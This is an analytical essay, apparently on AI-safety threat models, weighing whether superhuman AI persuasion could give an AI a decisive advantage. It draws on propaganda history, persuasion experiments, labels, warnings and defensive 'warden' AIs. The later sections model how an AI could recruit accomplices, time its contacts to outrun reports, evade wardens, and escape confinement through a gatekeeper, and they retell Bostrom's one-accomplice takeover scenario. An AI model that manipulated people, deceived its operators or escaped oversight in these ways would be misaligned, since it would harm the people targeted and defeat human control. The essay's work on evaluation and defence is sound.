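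Hitler's speeches were surprisingly weak propaganda. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which had an estimated total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They matched places he visited with similar places he did not, and compared how the vote changed in each. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero.

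The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election. The government had limited the campaign to six days, and the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign in person. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. He still lost, but the visits seem to have won him some votes.

This method can't detect an effect that reached visited and unvisited places equally, for example through national newspapers. Selb and Munzert think a large effect of that kind is unlikely, because the Nazis had little access to the mass media and most coverage of Hitler was negative. The result also doesn't show that he was a poor speaker, because his audiences may have consisted largely of people who already supported him.

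The Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election also had no detectable effect on votes. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American users more than once and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. At least 32 million Americans could have seen posts from the Russian accounts, but 1 percent of the users surveyed accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

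Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's Twitter campaign and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. The study covers only Twitter and can't rule out a very small effect. It also doesn't measure what Russia achieved by other means, such as stealing and publishing emails from the Democratic Party.

### What separates the strong cases from the weak ones

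Control of the media is probably the most important difference. In Germany, radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933. The country and the technology were the same, but control of the broadcasts had changed. When the Nazis had to rely on speeches, their rivals controlled the radio, and the speeches had little effect except in a short campaign with almost no opposition. The Russian accounts couldn't silence anybody, and they supplied only 4 of every 145 posts that users received from the three sources, or less than 3 percent.

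The effects of propaganda also depended on people's existing beliefs. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased deportations of Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism but reduced them where anti-Semitism had historically been low. Deportations often followed denunciations by neighbours. The Nazi cohort effect was also largest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

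However, an audience's prior agreement doesn't help with every goal. Propaganda can push sympathisers into more extreme action, but it can't gain a candidate votes from people who would already vote for him. The Russian accounts mostly reached strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

Length of exposure seems to matter more for lasting beliefs than for immediate behaviour. Five weeks of radio were enough to change votes, while the attitudes that persisted for half a century followed years of exposure in childhood. These few cases differ in many other ways, including the amount of violence, so they can't show exactly how much each factor contributed.

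### Propaganda that works without changing minds

A state can also stay in control by distracting people rather than convincing them that it is right. In 2017, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of leaked emails from a district propaganda office in China. The emails contained more than 43,000 social media posts, almost all by government employees posing as ordinary citizens. From these, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across the country.

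The writers mostly avoided arguments and praised the country, its history and its symbols, although many observers had assumed they were arguing with critics. The posts came in bursts, often when protests seemed more likely, which suggests they were meant to change the subject. A debating contest between humans and AI wouldn't measure the ability to change the subject.

Censorship can also work because people don't look for the information it blocks. In a 2019 study, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for getting past China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news sites. Some students also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including rewards for correctly answering quizzes about it. They kept reading it after the encouragement ended,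 and they became more critical of the government.

Propaganda may also discourage dissent by making the government look strong. The political scientist Haifeng Huang reported in 2015 that Chinese students who knew more of the government's propaganda thought the government was better at maintaining control and were less willing to take part in dissent, though they weren't more satisfied with it. The survey shows a correlation, so students who were already cautious might have paid more attention in their politics classes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of state media articles, cites other research linking exposure to state media with less protest.

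Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people in a city oppose the government, but each will protest only if they expect at least 1,000 others to come. If they all expect 12 percent of the group to turn out, or about 1,200 people, they all go. If a military parade lowers that expectation to 8 percent, or about 800 people, they all stay home. They oppose the government as much as before, but lowering the turnout they expect by four percentage points has reduced the protest from 10,000 people to none.

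In practice, people have different thresholds, so the change would usually be less abrupt. But the example shows why a small effect on the right belief can matter more than a large effect on political opinions. An AI without police could try to exploit this by using thousands of fake accounts to make opposition look hopeless. This would be a bluff, and people might discover it by talking to their neighbours.

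### What states have achieved with language models

AI can already write propaganda about as persuasive as what states have used. Stanford HAI described an experiment, published in 2024, in which researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans to compare articles from covert campaigns, probably run by Russia or Iran, with versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24 percent of people who hadn't read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those who read a GPT-3 version. Today's models are far more capable, so poor writing is unlikely to be what holds a propaganda ministry back.

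Real operations have mainly gained volume from generative AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using the technology. They examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site doubled its output and its articles remained about as persuasive, but twice as many articles don't necessarily reach twice as many readers.

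OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-generated posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none. OpenAI concluded that AI content wasn't the decisive factor in their reach, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it probably mattered more.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake think tank with a website, a list of famous experts and an index that rated Russia favourably. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation's social media posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. A China-linked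 operation that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked reached only the first category, and OpenAI found most of its posts got little or no visible engagement.

Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that a pro-Russian campaign emails examples of its own fake content to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. Presumably even an article debunking the content would give it a larger audience.

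These cases may understate what states can do, since the most successful covert operations are the hardest to find. OpenAI sees little of what operators do with other companies' models. Audience figures also don't measure persuasion, and a campaign with few viewers could matter if one of them were a government minister. Still, nothing in this evidence suggests that AI has given a foreign state control over public opinion in another country.

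AI was useful to a Chinese operation described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, but the operation already had the staff, the fake accounts and the ability to frighten people. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. The staff flooded websites with posts, filed false complaints against dissidents' accounts and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

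Daepp and eight co-authors (2025) interviewed people who make or combat AI propaganda in Taiwan and India. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an impact. A test that only measures whether people can spot a fake would therefore miss much of what propagandists do with AI.

### How state media can influence the models themselves

States can also influence what AI tells people without running the AI. Language models learn from large amounts of online text, and state media are plentiful and often free to read. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for text that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent), about 41 times the number of documents from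 Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, almost 24 percent matched.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. After it was trained on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect a general tendency for Chinese writing to favour China.

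The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. In a blind comparison of answers from GPT-3.5, human raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly there, the less free the press was, the more models tended to favour the government in the local language. The main results held with newer models.

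These figures measure the models' answers, not what users believe after reading them. The slant also does not show that the AI is a skilled manipulator, because repeating the state's language requires no plan to persuade anyone. Users may not realise where that language came from.

### A brilliant writer and an ordinary manager

An AI that writes better propaganda than any ministry but controls no channel would have to open new accounts, buy adverts or convince people to repeat its messages. Its writing might be very persuasive to anyone who read it, but low take-up would limit its total effect, as it does for political chatbots. It also couldn't remove its opponents' replies, teach children for years or punish anybody. The Russian accounts in 2016 and the Nazi party before it controlled the radio had similar limits.

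If an AI took over a popular chatbot, its extra influence would come from controlling that channel, not from better writing.

Suppose a second AI writes no better than an average press officer but works inside a state propaganda apparatus. If it runs the apparatus, it decides what the broadcasters say, which posts the censors remove and whom the police visit. It doesn't need to write brilliantly, because the apparatus already has an audience and can silence rivals. If it only advises officials, it has this influence only while they follow its advice. Its most important task may then be to persuade a few officials rather than the public.

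The second AI could also strengthen the apparatus by doing the work of many people. The Chinese government's estimated 448 million posts a year come to about 14 a second, which fifteen copies of a model could produce if each wrote one post a second. Surveillance could change more, because a state can record far more conversations than its officials have time to read. An AI could read most of them and pick out people who might organise a protest.

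The ordinary AI that runs an apparatus comes closer to the baseline than the brilliant writer does, because propaganda's largest effects have depended on powers the writer lacks. It could exceed the apparatus as humans currently run it just by working faster, but that wouldn't make it superhuman at manipulation in any one conversation. The people who gave it control might also be able to take that control back, which they couldn't do with a skill of its own.

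A state apparatus is a better baseline for political power than a debating champion or an advertising agency, because governments have used such institutions to stay in office for decades. An AI that matched one would still not have a decisive strategic advantage, since even the most effective apparatus usually controls only one country and can fail there. East Germany had state television, censorship and an enormous secret police force, but its government still lost power after the mass protests of 1989. In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM kept broadcasting until July 1994, when a rebel army defeated the government it supported.

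## The combined resistance of humanity as the baseline

To exceed the combined resistance of humanity, an AI would have to overcome the kind of mass refusal that brought down East Germany's government, wherever such refusal arose.

"Combined resistance" can mean humanity's pooled persuasive skill, which an AI exceeds if it persuades people better than all human persuaders working together. It can also mean the defences of the people the AI targets, such as doubt, fact-checking and stubbornness. A third meaning is the organised response of everyone who objects, including people the AI never contacts.

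Suppose an AI tries to talk a laboratory technician into sending a dangerous sample to a stranger. The AI exceeds humanity's pooled skill if no team of human swindlers could do as well with the same technician. It overcomes the technician's defences if the technician agrees. To overcome the organised response, it also needs a safety officer to countersign the shipment, a courier to accept the parcel, and no colleague to notice the missing vial in time. An AI that exceeds humanity's pooled skill could still fail if the safety officer refuses to sign.

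### Why persuasive skill does not add up

Grace's version of Bostrom's definition compares an AI with humanity's pooled skill. Pooling persuaders against a single target adds less than their number suggests, because they repeat one another. Suppose ten arguments could each move a voter by one point, and every campaigner knows five of them, picked at random. The first campaigner moves the voter by 5 points. About half of the second campaigner's arguments are repeats, so they add about 2.5 points. The third adds about 1.25, and a thousand campaigners together can't exceed 10.

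Experiments with AI also suggest diminishing returns. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, an AI at full speed made about three times as many claims as the slowed-down version, but this added only about four points to an effect of about ten. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling the AI to be brief cut its words by about half and its claims by about a third, but the shorter conversations worked about as well.

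Larger groups can be harder to manipulate because one person's suspicion can protect everybody else. Suppose each employee independently has a 5 percent chance of recognising a fraudulent email. Once 50 of them have seen it, the chance that at least one has spotted the fraud is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, and that person can warn the rest. Institutions add to this resistance by requiring several people to agree, keeping records, or delaying when decisions take effect.

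Groups aren't always harder to influence than their members, though. People in a group can talk each other into something that each would have rejected alone. And if any employee can let an intruder in, hiring more employees gives the intruder more people to try.

### Whether people are hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people must have evolved ways to filter what others tell them. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, they would lose so much that they would do better to stop listening, and communication would die out. It hasn't, so listeners must be rejecting enough falsehoods to make listening worthwhile. They can judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and compare what the speaker says with what they already believe.

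Hugo Mercier, a co-author, extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He thinks that humans started out stubborn and evolved to accept more when they had good reason to. If so, someone too tired or distracted to think should fall back on their existing beliefs instead of believing anything they hear. This would help explain why brainwashing works so badly. After the Korean War, only 21 of the thousands of American prisoners held in Chinese and North Korean camps refused to go home. Mercier also points out that people often profess a wild rumour without acting as they would if they were sure of it.

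The weak effects of late campaign contact, Hitler's speeches and Russian Twitter accounts all fit this view, but conversations with AI fit it less well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. More than a quarter of the checkable claims it made in favour were plainly false, but participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them.

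Some of the results support Mercier. The AI shifted 16 percent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the debunking conversations had a large effect on what they wrote, while the conversations promoting a conspiracy had little. It may be easier to persuade people that a conspiracy theory might be true than to get them to act on it.

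People don't seem to notice the falsehoods, however. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the other person felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

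One possible explanation is that people rely on detail to judge a speaker's competence, and detail is a less reliable sign when the speaker is an AI. It is decent evidence in a human speaker because a person who can produce three dozen relevant facts in fifteen minutes has usually studied the subject, and a person who invents them risks being caught by someone they will meet again. An AI can invent detail as easily as it can recall it. Vigilance also works better when people can tell they were given bad advice. Some of Claude's quiz-takers could, but someone who talks about immigration policy for fourteen minutes rarely finds out who was right.

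People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, although an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it.

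### Labels, warnings and inoculation

If people drop their guard with an AI, telling them it is an AI won't necessarily help. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label of this kind on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot moved opinions on policy by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 with it. The label added almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of those who didn't see it also said they had talked to an AI.

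Labels on written messages carry more information, because readers often can't tell who wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages that were all written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, though these judgements can differ from how far an argument moves people.

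Telling people what the AI is trying to do reduces its influence more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, and the chatbot's effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. This kind of disclosure requires somebody who knows the AI's goal and is willing to reveal it, so it is a poor defence against an AI that deceives its own operators.

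However, a general warning might be enough. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people before they talked with an AI that someone can prompt an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warnings don't seem to have worked by making them dismiss everything an AI says.

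Warnings don't always protect people from AI persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and the AI was about as effective as before. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a shopping assistant that promoted a fifth of the books in an online catalogue. With no warning, 61.2 percent of shoppers chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used an ordinary search page that listed promoted books near the top. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the assistant's share only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Perhaps a warning helps people keep an opinion they already have but does little to help them choose between books they don't know.

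Inoculation is a more elaborate kind of warning. In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people who practise on a weakened form of an argument will resist the full version better, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments that confirmed the effect and found that it extends to arguments the inoculation didn't cover. It also describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

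Recognising manipulation doesn't always help people resist it, though. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites five studies in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that used manipulative techniques. Explaining the techniques beforehand didn't significantly reduce how often people followed the AI's steering. Alerts at the moment of manipulation did, from 71.7 to 53.7 percent, but only when people didn't also have to write a response. With about 30 people in each group, the differences between the versions are uncertain.

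### Rival persuaders

A warning can make people careful, and an opponent can go further by explaining what is wrong with a particular argument. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competition between opposing arguments in experiments about limits on urban growth and a rally by a hate group. When people read equally strong arguments on both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. The side with the stronger argument tended to win even if the other side repeated its own more often. A weak reply to a strong argument could even move people further towards the strong one.

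An organised human response to a persuasive AI might therefore fail if the humans' arguments are weaker than the AI's, however many people join in. A rival AI could supply arguments of similar quality. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Some consulted a single AI that argued for a randomly assigned answer, and others consulted two copies of the AI that argued for opposite answers. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two AIs and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one. People who started with the right answer abandoned it in about half the sessions in which a single AI argued for the wrong one.

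Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. People were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate between two AIs and 57.6 percent afterwards. Advice from a single AI did not improve their accuracy. Each question had two possible answers, so even after the debate people did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

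A rival can also repair damage afterwards. After each conversation in which an AI promoted a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues had the AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the conspiracy then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This was close to an ideal correction, because the participants also learned that the AI had misled them, and the correcting AI knew exactly what they had heard. Exposing the persuader without rebutting its claims may do less. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books their assistant had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 points, from a starting level between 30 and 39 percent.

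The timing of opposing messages can decide which one prevails. Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that when such messages arrive at different times, people tend to give more weight to the latest, because the effect of the earlier one has faded. This favours a late correction in an argument about beliefs, but a correction doesn't help once the technician has posted the sample.

### One accomplice, everyone, or the first report

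The protection from all these defences depends on how many people the AI has to persuade. Let p be the chance that one approach succeeds, and assume the approaches are independent, so knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's.

If any one person will do, the AI fails only if everyone refuses. With n approaches,

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI approaches 500 employees and each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to help it, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. The AI's odds may be better than that, because it doesn't have to choose people at random. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that many people stayed anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated conversations, while those with more trust in AI and more agreeable personalities were easier to persuade.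 An AI that could identify such people would need far fewer than 500 approaches.

If all k people must agree,

chance of success = p^k

If an AI needs five people to agree and has an independent 50 percent chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. Even with an 80 percent chance for each person, it would succeed only about a third of the time. Requiring several signatures therefore protects more than training one guard to be twice as sceptical. The protection disappears where one person can decide alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI that wins over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages. That would be partly a bargain rather than manipulation, but the AI would need only one person's agreement.

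Most real attempts also carry a risk of exposure. Suppose each approach has a chance p of succeeding and a chance r of leading to a report, and that the first report ends the attempt. Otherwise the person just says no, and the AI moves on to somebody else. These quiet refusals change nothing, so only the approaches that end the attempt matter. If the AI can keep trying for as long as it likes,

chance of success before the first report = p / (p + r)

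With p at 1 percent and r at 5 percent, that is 1/6, or about 17 percent. Having 500 people to approach hardly helps, because one of the two outcomes will usually occur within the first few dozen approaches. The result depends only on the ratio of p to r. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness raises its chance to 29 percent, and so does halving the risk of a report by choosing people who are more likely to keep quiet.

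The authorities also have to act on the reports. If they act only after m reports, the AI's chance of finding an accomplice rises to 1 − (r / (p + r))^m, which is 42 percent with three reports and 84 percent with ten. An AI with high throughput can also contact all 500 people in the same minute, without waiting for answers. Nobody can then raise the alarm in time to prevent the other contacts, and the AI's chance of finding an accomplice returns to 99 percent. In that case, reports help only if someone can still undo what the accomplice has done.

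Nobody has measured r for a serious attempt at manipulation, but low-stakes experiments suggest it could be small. In the main persuasion condition of the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3 percent of shoppers noticed any bias. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80 percent never did. But an employee asked to break a safety rule might be more alert than a shopper who is recommended a book, and might have a duty to report the request.

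Hiding the attempt can also make it less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told the assistant to conceal its intent, the share of people who noticed bias fell from 22.3 to 14.6 percent, but the share who chose a promoted book also fell, from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. Only 22.4 percent chose one when using the search page, so concealment cut the assistant's persuasive effect by more than half while reducing noticing by only a third. If everyone who noticed had reported it, the AI would have persuaded fewer people per report by hiding its intent.

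### When everyone consults the same AI

The calculations above can be badly wrong if people's answers aren't independent. Suppose the 1 percent means that an AI has one cover story, with a 1 percent chance of fooling everybody and a 99 percent chance of fooling nobody. Then approaching 500 people gives the same 1 percent chance of success as approaching one, so dependence protects the organisation here.

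It does the opposite when several people must agree. Imagine that the five people with a 50 percent chance each all ask the same AI assistant for advice and follow it. If the assistant is mistaken or compromised, all five agree together, so the chance of success is 50 percent instead of 3. They don't have to follow it every time for this to matter. If c is the chance that the assistant decides for everyone, and they otherwise judge independently,

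chance of success = c × p + (1 − c) × p^k

If c is only 20 percent, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 12.5 percent, four times the chance with independent judgement. The five signatures no longer represent five separate checks. Reporting can fail in the same way, because one wrong answer from the assistant could silence every employee who asks it whether a request looks suspicious.

Carro and colleagues found signs of this problem in panels of language models acting as judges. Adding more models didn't significantly improve a panel's accuracy. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the panel was diverse. A society that relied on one or two AI models for advice could therefore be easier to steer than its size suggests, even if each model were a good adviser on average.

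### Whether defensive AIs belong in the baseline

People could also use AI to protect themselves, which raises the question of whether "humanity's resistance" should include it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of this protection. In the study, 120 people made decisions with an AI, such as whom to hire, how to invest, or which files a program could read. In half of the tasks, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests. It achieved this goal 65.4 percent of the time, although some people might have made the same choice without it. For some participants, a second AI, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private advice. This reduced the manipulator's success rate to 30.4 percent, even though the warden was the weaker model.

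What that would mean for an organisation depends on its rules. Suppose an AI is working on five people, and its chances with each are the same as in the experiment:

| Whom the AI must persuade | Chance without wardens | Chance with wardens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the five | 99.5% | 84% |
| At least three of the five | 77% | 17% |
| All five | 12% | 0.3% |

The wardens make little difference if one accomplice is enough, but an enormous difference if everyone must agree. The table again assumes independence, though, and five copies of the same warden would tend to miss the same trick, so the true bottom-right figure would probably be much higher. Wachowiak and colleagues also told the manipulator to pursue its goal while staying in character, and didn't ask it to get past a warden. An AI that expected a warden could write messages designed both to manipulate the target and to avoid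 the warden's suspicion.

Wardens also give false alarms. When the first AI honestly recommended the right choice, adding a warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make it. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations are manipulative. Wardens would prevent about 35 bad decisions (100 × 0.35) and about 850 good ones (9,900 × 0.086). If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, wardens would be worth having only if at least about one conversation in five was manipulative. Some of the mistakes wardens caused did little harm, since people who refused an honest AI access to a folder often offered it the particular file it needed. Unnecessary refusals also matter less when a bad decision could be disastrous. For someone guarding a dangerous laboratory, preventing one disaster could justify thousands of them.

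The case for including defensive AIs in the baseline is that an AI trying to take power would face whatever defences existed at the time, including AIs like the one that screened the bank managers' calls. The same reasoning applies to rival AIs that argue the other side and to AIs that help investigators connect reports from different companies.

A baseline that includes defensive AIs would change with every new model. An AI might be superhuman in March but not in April, without becoming any less persuasive, because a rival company released a better defensive AI. The word "superhuman" would also be misleading for a comparison that is partly with other machines. A defensive AI also counts as resistance only if it is working for the people it protects. One that the attacker had copied, compromised or persuaded to cooperate would belong on the attacker's side of the comparison.

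Safeguards inside the persuading AI raise a similar problem. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Such safeguards protect the public as long as they hold, but they do so by limiting the AI, without making people more resistant. Someone measuring the AI's ability to overcome human resistance would therefore have to remove them first.

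It makes sense to keep two baselines and state which one a claim uses. Humanity without AI is the right comparison for calling a system superhuman, since it stays fairly stable and researchers can at least test parts of it. To predict whether the system could gain power, the right comparison is humanity with the AIs it has. That prediction requires estimates that judging a contest with a debater does not: how many people must agree, how quickly reports lead to action, and how many defenders rely on the same model.

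## From a persuasive advantage to a decisive one

An AI's skill at persuasion would give it a decisive strategic advantage if four premises were all true:

1. The AI exceeds some baseline at persuasion.
2. Exceeding that baseline lets it get a particular group of people to act.
3. Their actions give it a lead that nobody can reverse.
4. Its opponents, including other AIs, don't respond in time.

Contests with debaters are evidence for the first premise but provide little evidence about the others, which depend on who is being persuaded, what they control and who is watching them.

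Raising the baseline may only move the doubt from one premise to another. If an AI could gain a decisive advantage through persuasion only by exceeding the baseline, then

chance of a decisive advantage = chance of exceeding the baseline × chance of a decisive advantage if it does

Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining a decisive advantage through social manipulation, and a 50 percent chance of surpassing the best debaters. If it does surpass them, the chance that it gains a decisive advantage is 0.001 / 0.5, or 1 in 500. If the baseline is instead the combined resistance of humanity, and the AI has a 0.2 percent chance of overcoming it, the chance that an AI that does so gains a decisive advantage is 0.001 / 0.002, or 50 percent. That is 250 times higher, but the AI is also 250 times less likely to pass this baseline, so its overall chance of gaining a decisive advantage is still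 1 in 1,000.

The formula is incomplete if an AI can gain a decisive advantage without exceeding the baseline. If the baseline is harder to exceed, more of the dangerous systems will fall below it, and a company that tested only for superhuman persuasion would miss all of those.

### Which premise carries the weight

There is strong evidence that AI can outperform the best individual persuaders, at least in typed conversations. The evidence is weaker that it can get the right people to act, such as a technician who could copy the AI to an outside server. Even if the technician did this, the AI would only have a copy of itself on that server, and what it could do from there would depend on its other abilities.

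An AI that surpassed the total influence of the advertising and campaign industries could sway huge numbers of customers and voters. The main doubt is whether its lead would last, because customers can switch brands and voters can change their minds at the next election. Winners who want to make an election irreversible usually need more than persuasion. In March 1933, for example, the Nazis passed a law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament, after arresting or excluding the Communist members and with storm troopers in the building.

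If an AI had the influence of a state's propaganda apparatus, it could probably get a population to act. But the argument that it would have this influence is incomplete, because it omits how the AI would obtain the apparatus's other powers. Even then, control of one country would be decisive only if that country had a large lead in something else, such as weapons.

If the baseline is the combined resistance of humanity, the whole argument depends on the claim that an AI could surpass it. The other premises follow almost by definition, because if an AI could overcome everything that stops a society from being steered, nobody would be left who could reverse its lead or respond in time. Saying that such an AI would have a decisive advantage therefore tells us very little.

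To make a claim that could turn out false, an evaluator has to describe the resistance without mentioning the outcome. For example, an evaluator could test whether an AI can get three officers, each with a defensive AI, to approve a forbidden transfer within a day. Whether passing that test would lead to control of the world would still be an open question.

Even on its strongest reading, this baseline doesn't quite guarantee control, because persuasion can't remove every obstacle. A time lock on a bank vault stays shut however persuasive the thief is. Resistance can also return after an AI overcomes it, so the AI would need some way to keep suppressing it.

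### When one accomplice is enough

In the opposite case, the manipulation is ordinary and the decisive advantage comes from something else. In Bostrom's one-accomplice scenario, an AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. It finds someone on the internet to receive the vials and mix their contents. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker, and builds better machines.

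Bostrom thinks a single "pliable accomplice" would probably be enough to get the AI through the secret part of its plan, after which it could build its own machinery. The AI could pay, blackmail or fool the accomplice, and only fooling them is clearly manipulation. He describes the AI as superhuman only in designing the proteins and the later machines.

In this story, the AI doesn't have to exceed any of the four baselines. Getting the person to act is fairly easy, and opponents don't respond because they don't know anything is happening. The claim of a lasting lead depends entirely on the technology. AI programs have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but nobody has built anything like the story's molecular machine.

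A simple test of whether manipulation or technology is decisive is which improvement would help the AI more. Suppose a plan requires a technology that has a 1 percent chance of working and an accomplice whom the AI has a 90 percent chance of finding. The plan then has a 0.9 percent chance of success. Perfect manipulation would raise this only to 1 percent, but technology that was ten times as likely to work would raise it to 9 percent. If the technology were certain to work and only one closely guarded person could carry out the plan, persuasive skill would matter most.

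A suitable accomplice may be hard to find. A laboratory might check its customers' identities and refuse dangerous orders. The AI would then need an accomplice with the right credentials, and probably one willing to lie for it. Each such check means the AI must be better at manipulation, but the checks protect people only from plans that have to pass them. Bostrom warns against fixating on the details of the scenario, since an AI cleverer than its critics could probably find a better plan.

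### Persuading a gatekeeper

The comparison so far has involved very different tasks. Four of them cover most of the range:

| Task | Who must agree | What the AI gains | What could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting out of confinement | One gatekeeper | Access to the internet | Somebody notices and shuts it down |
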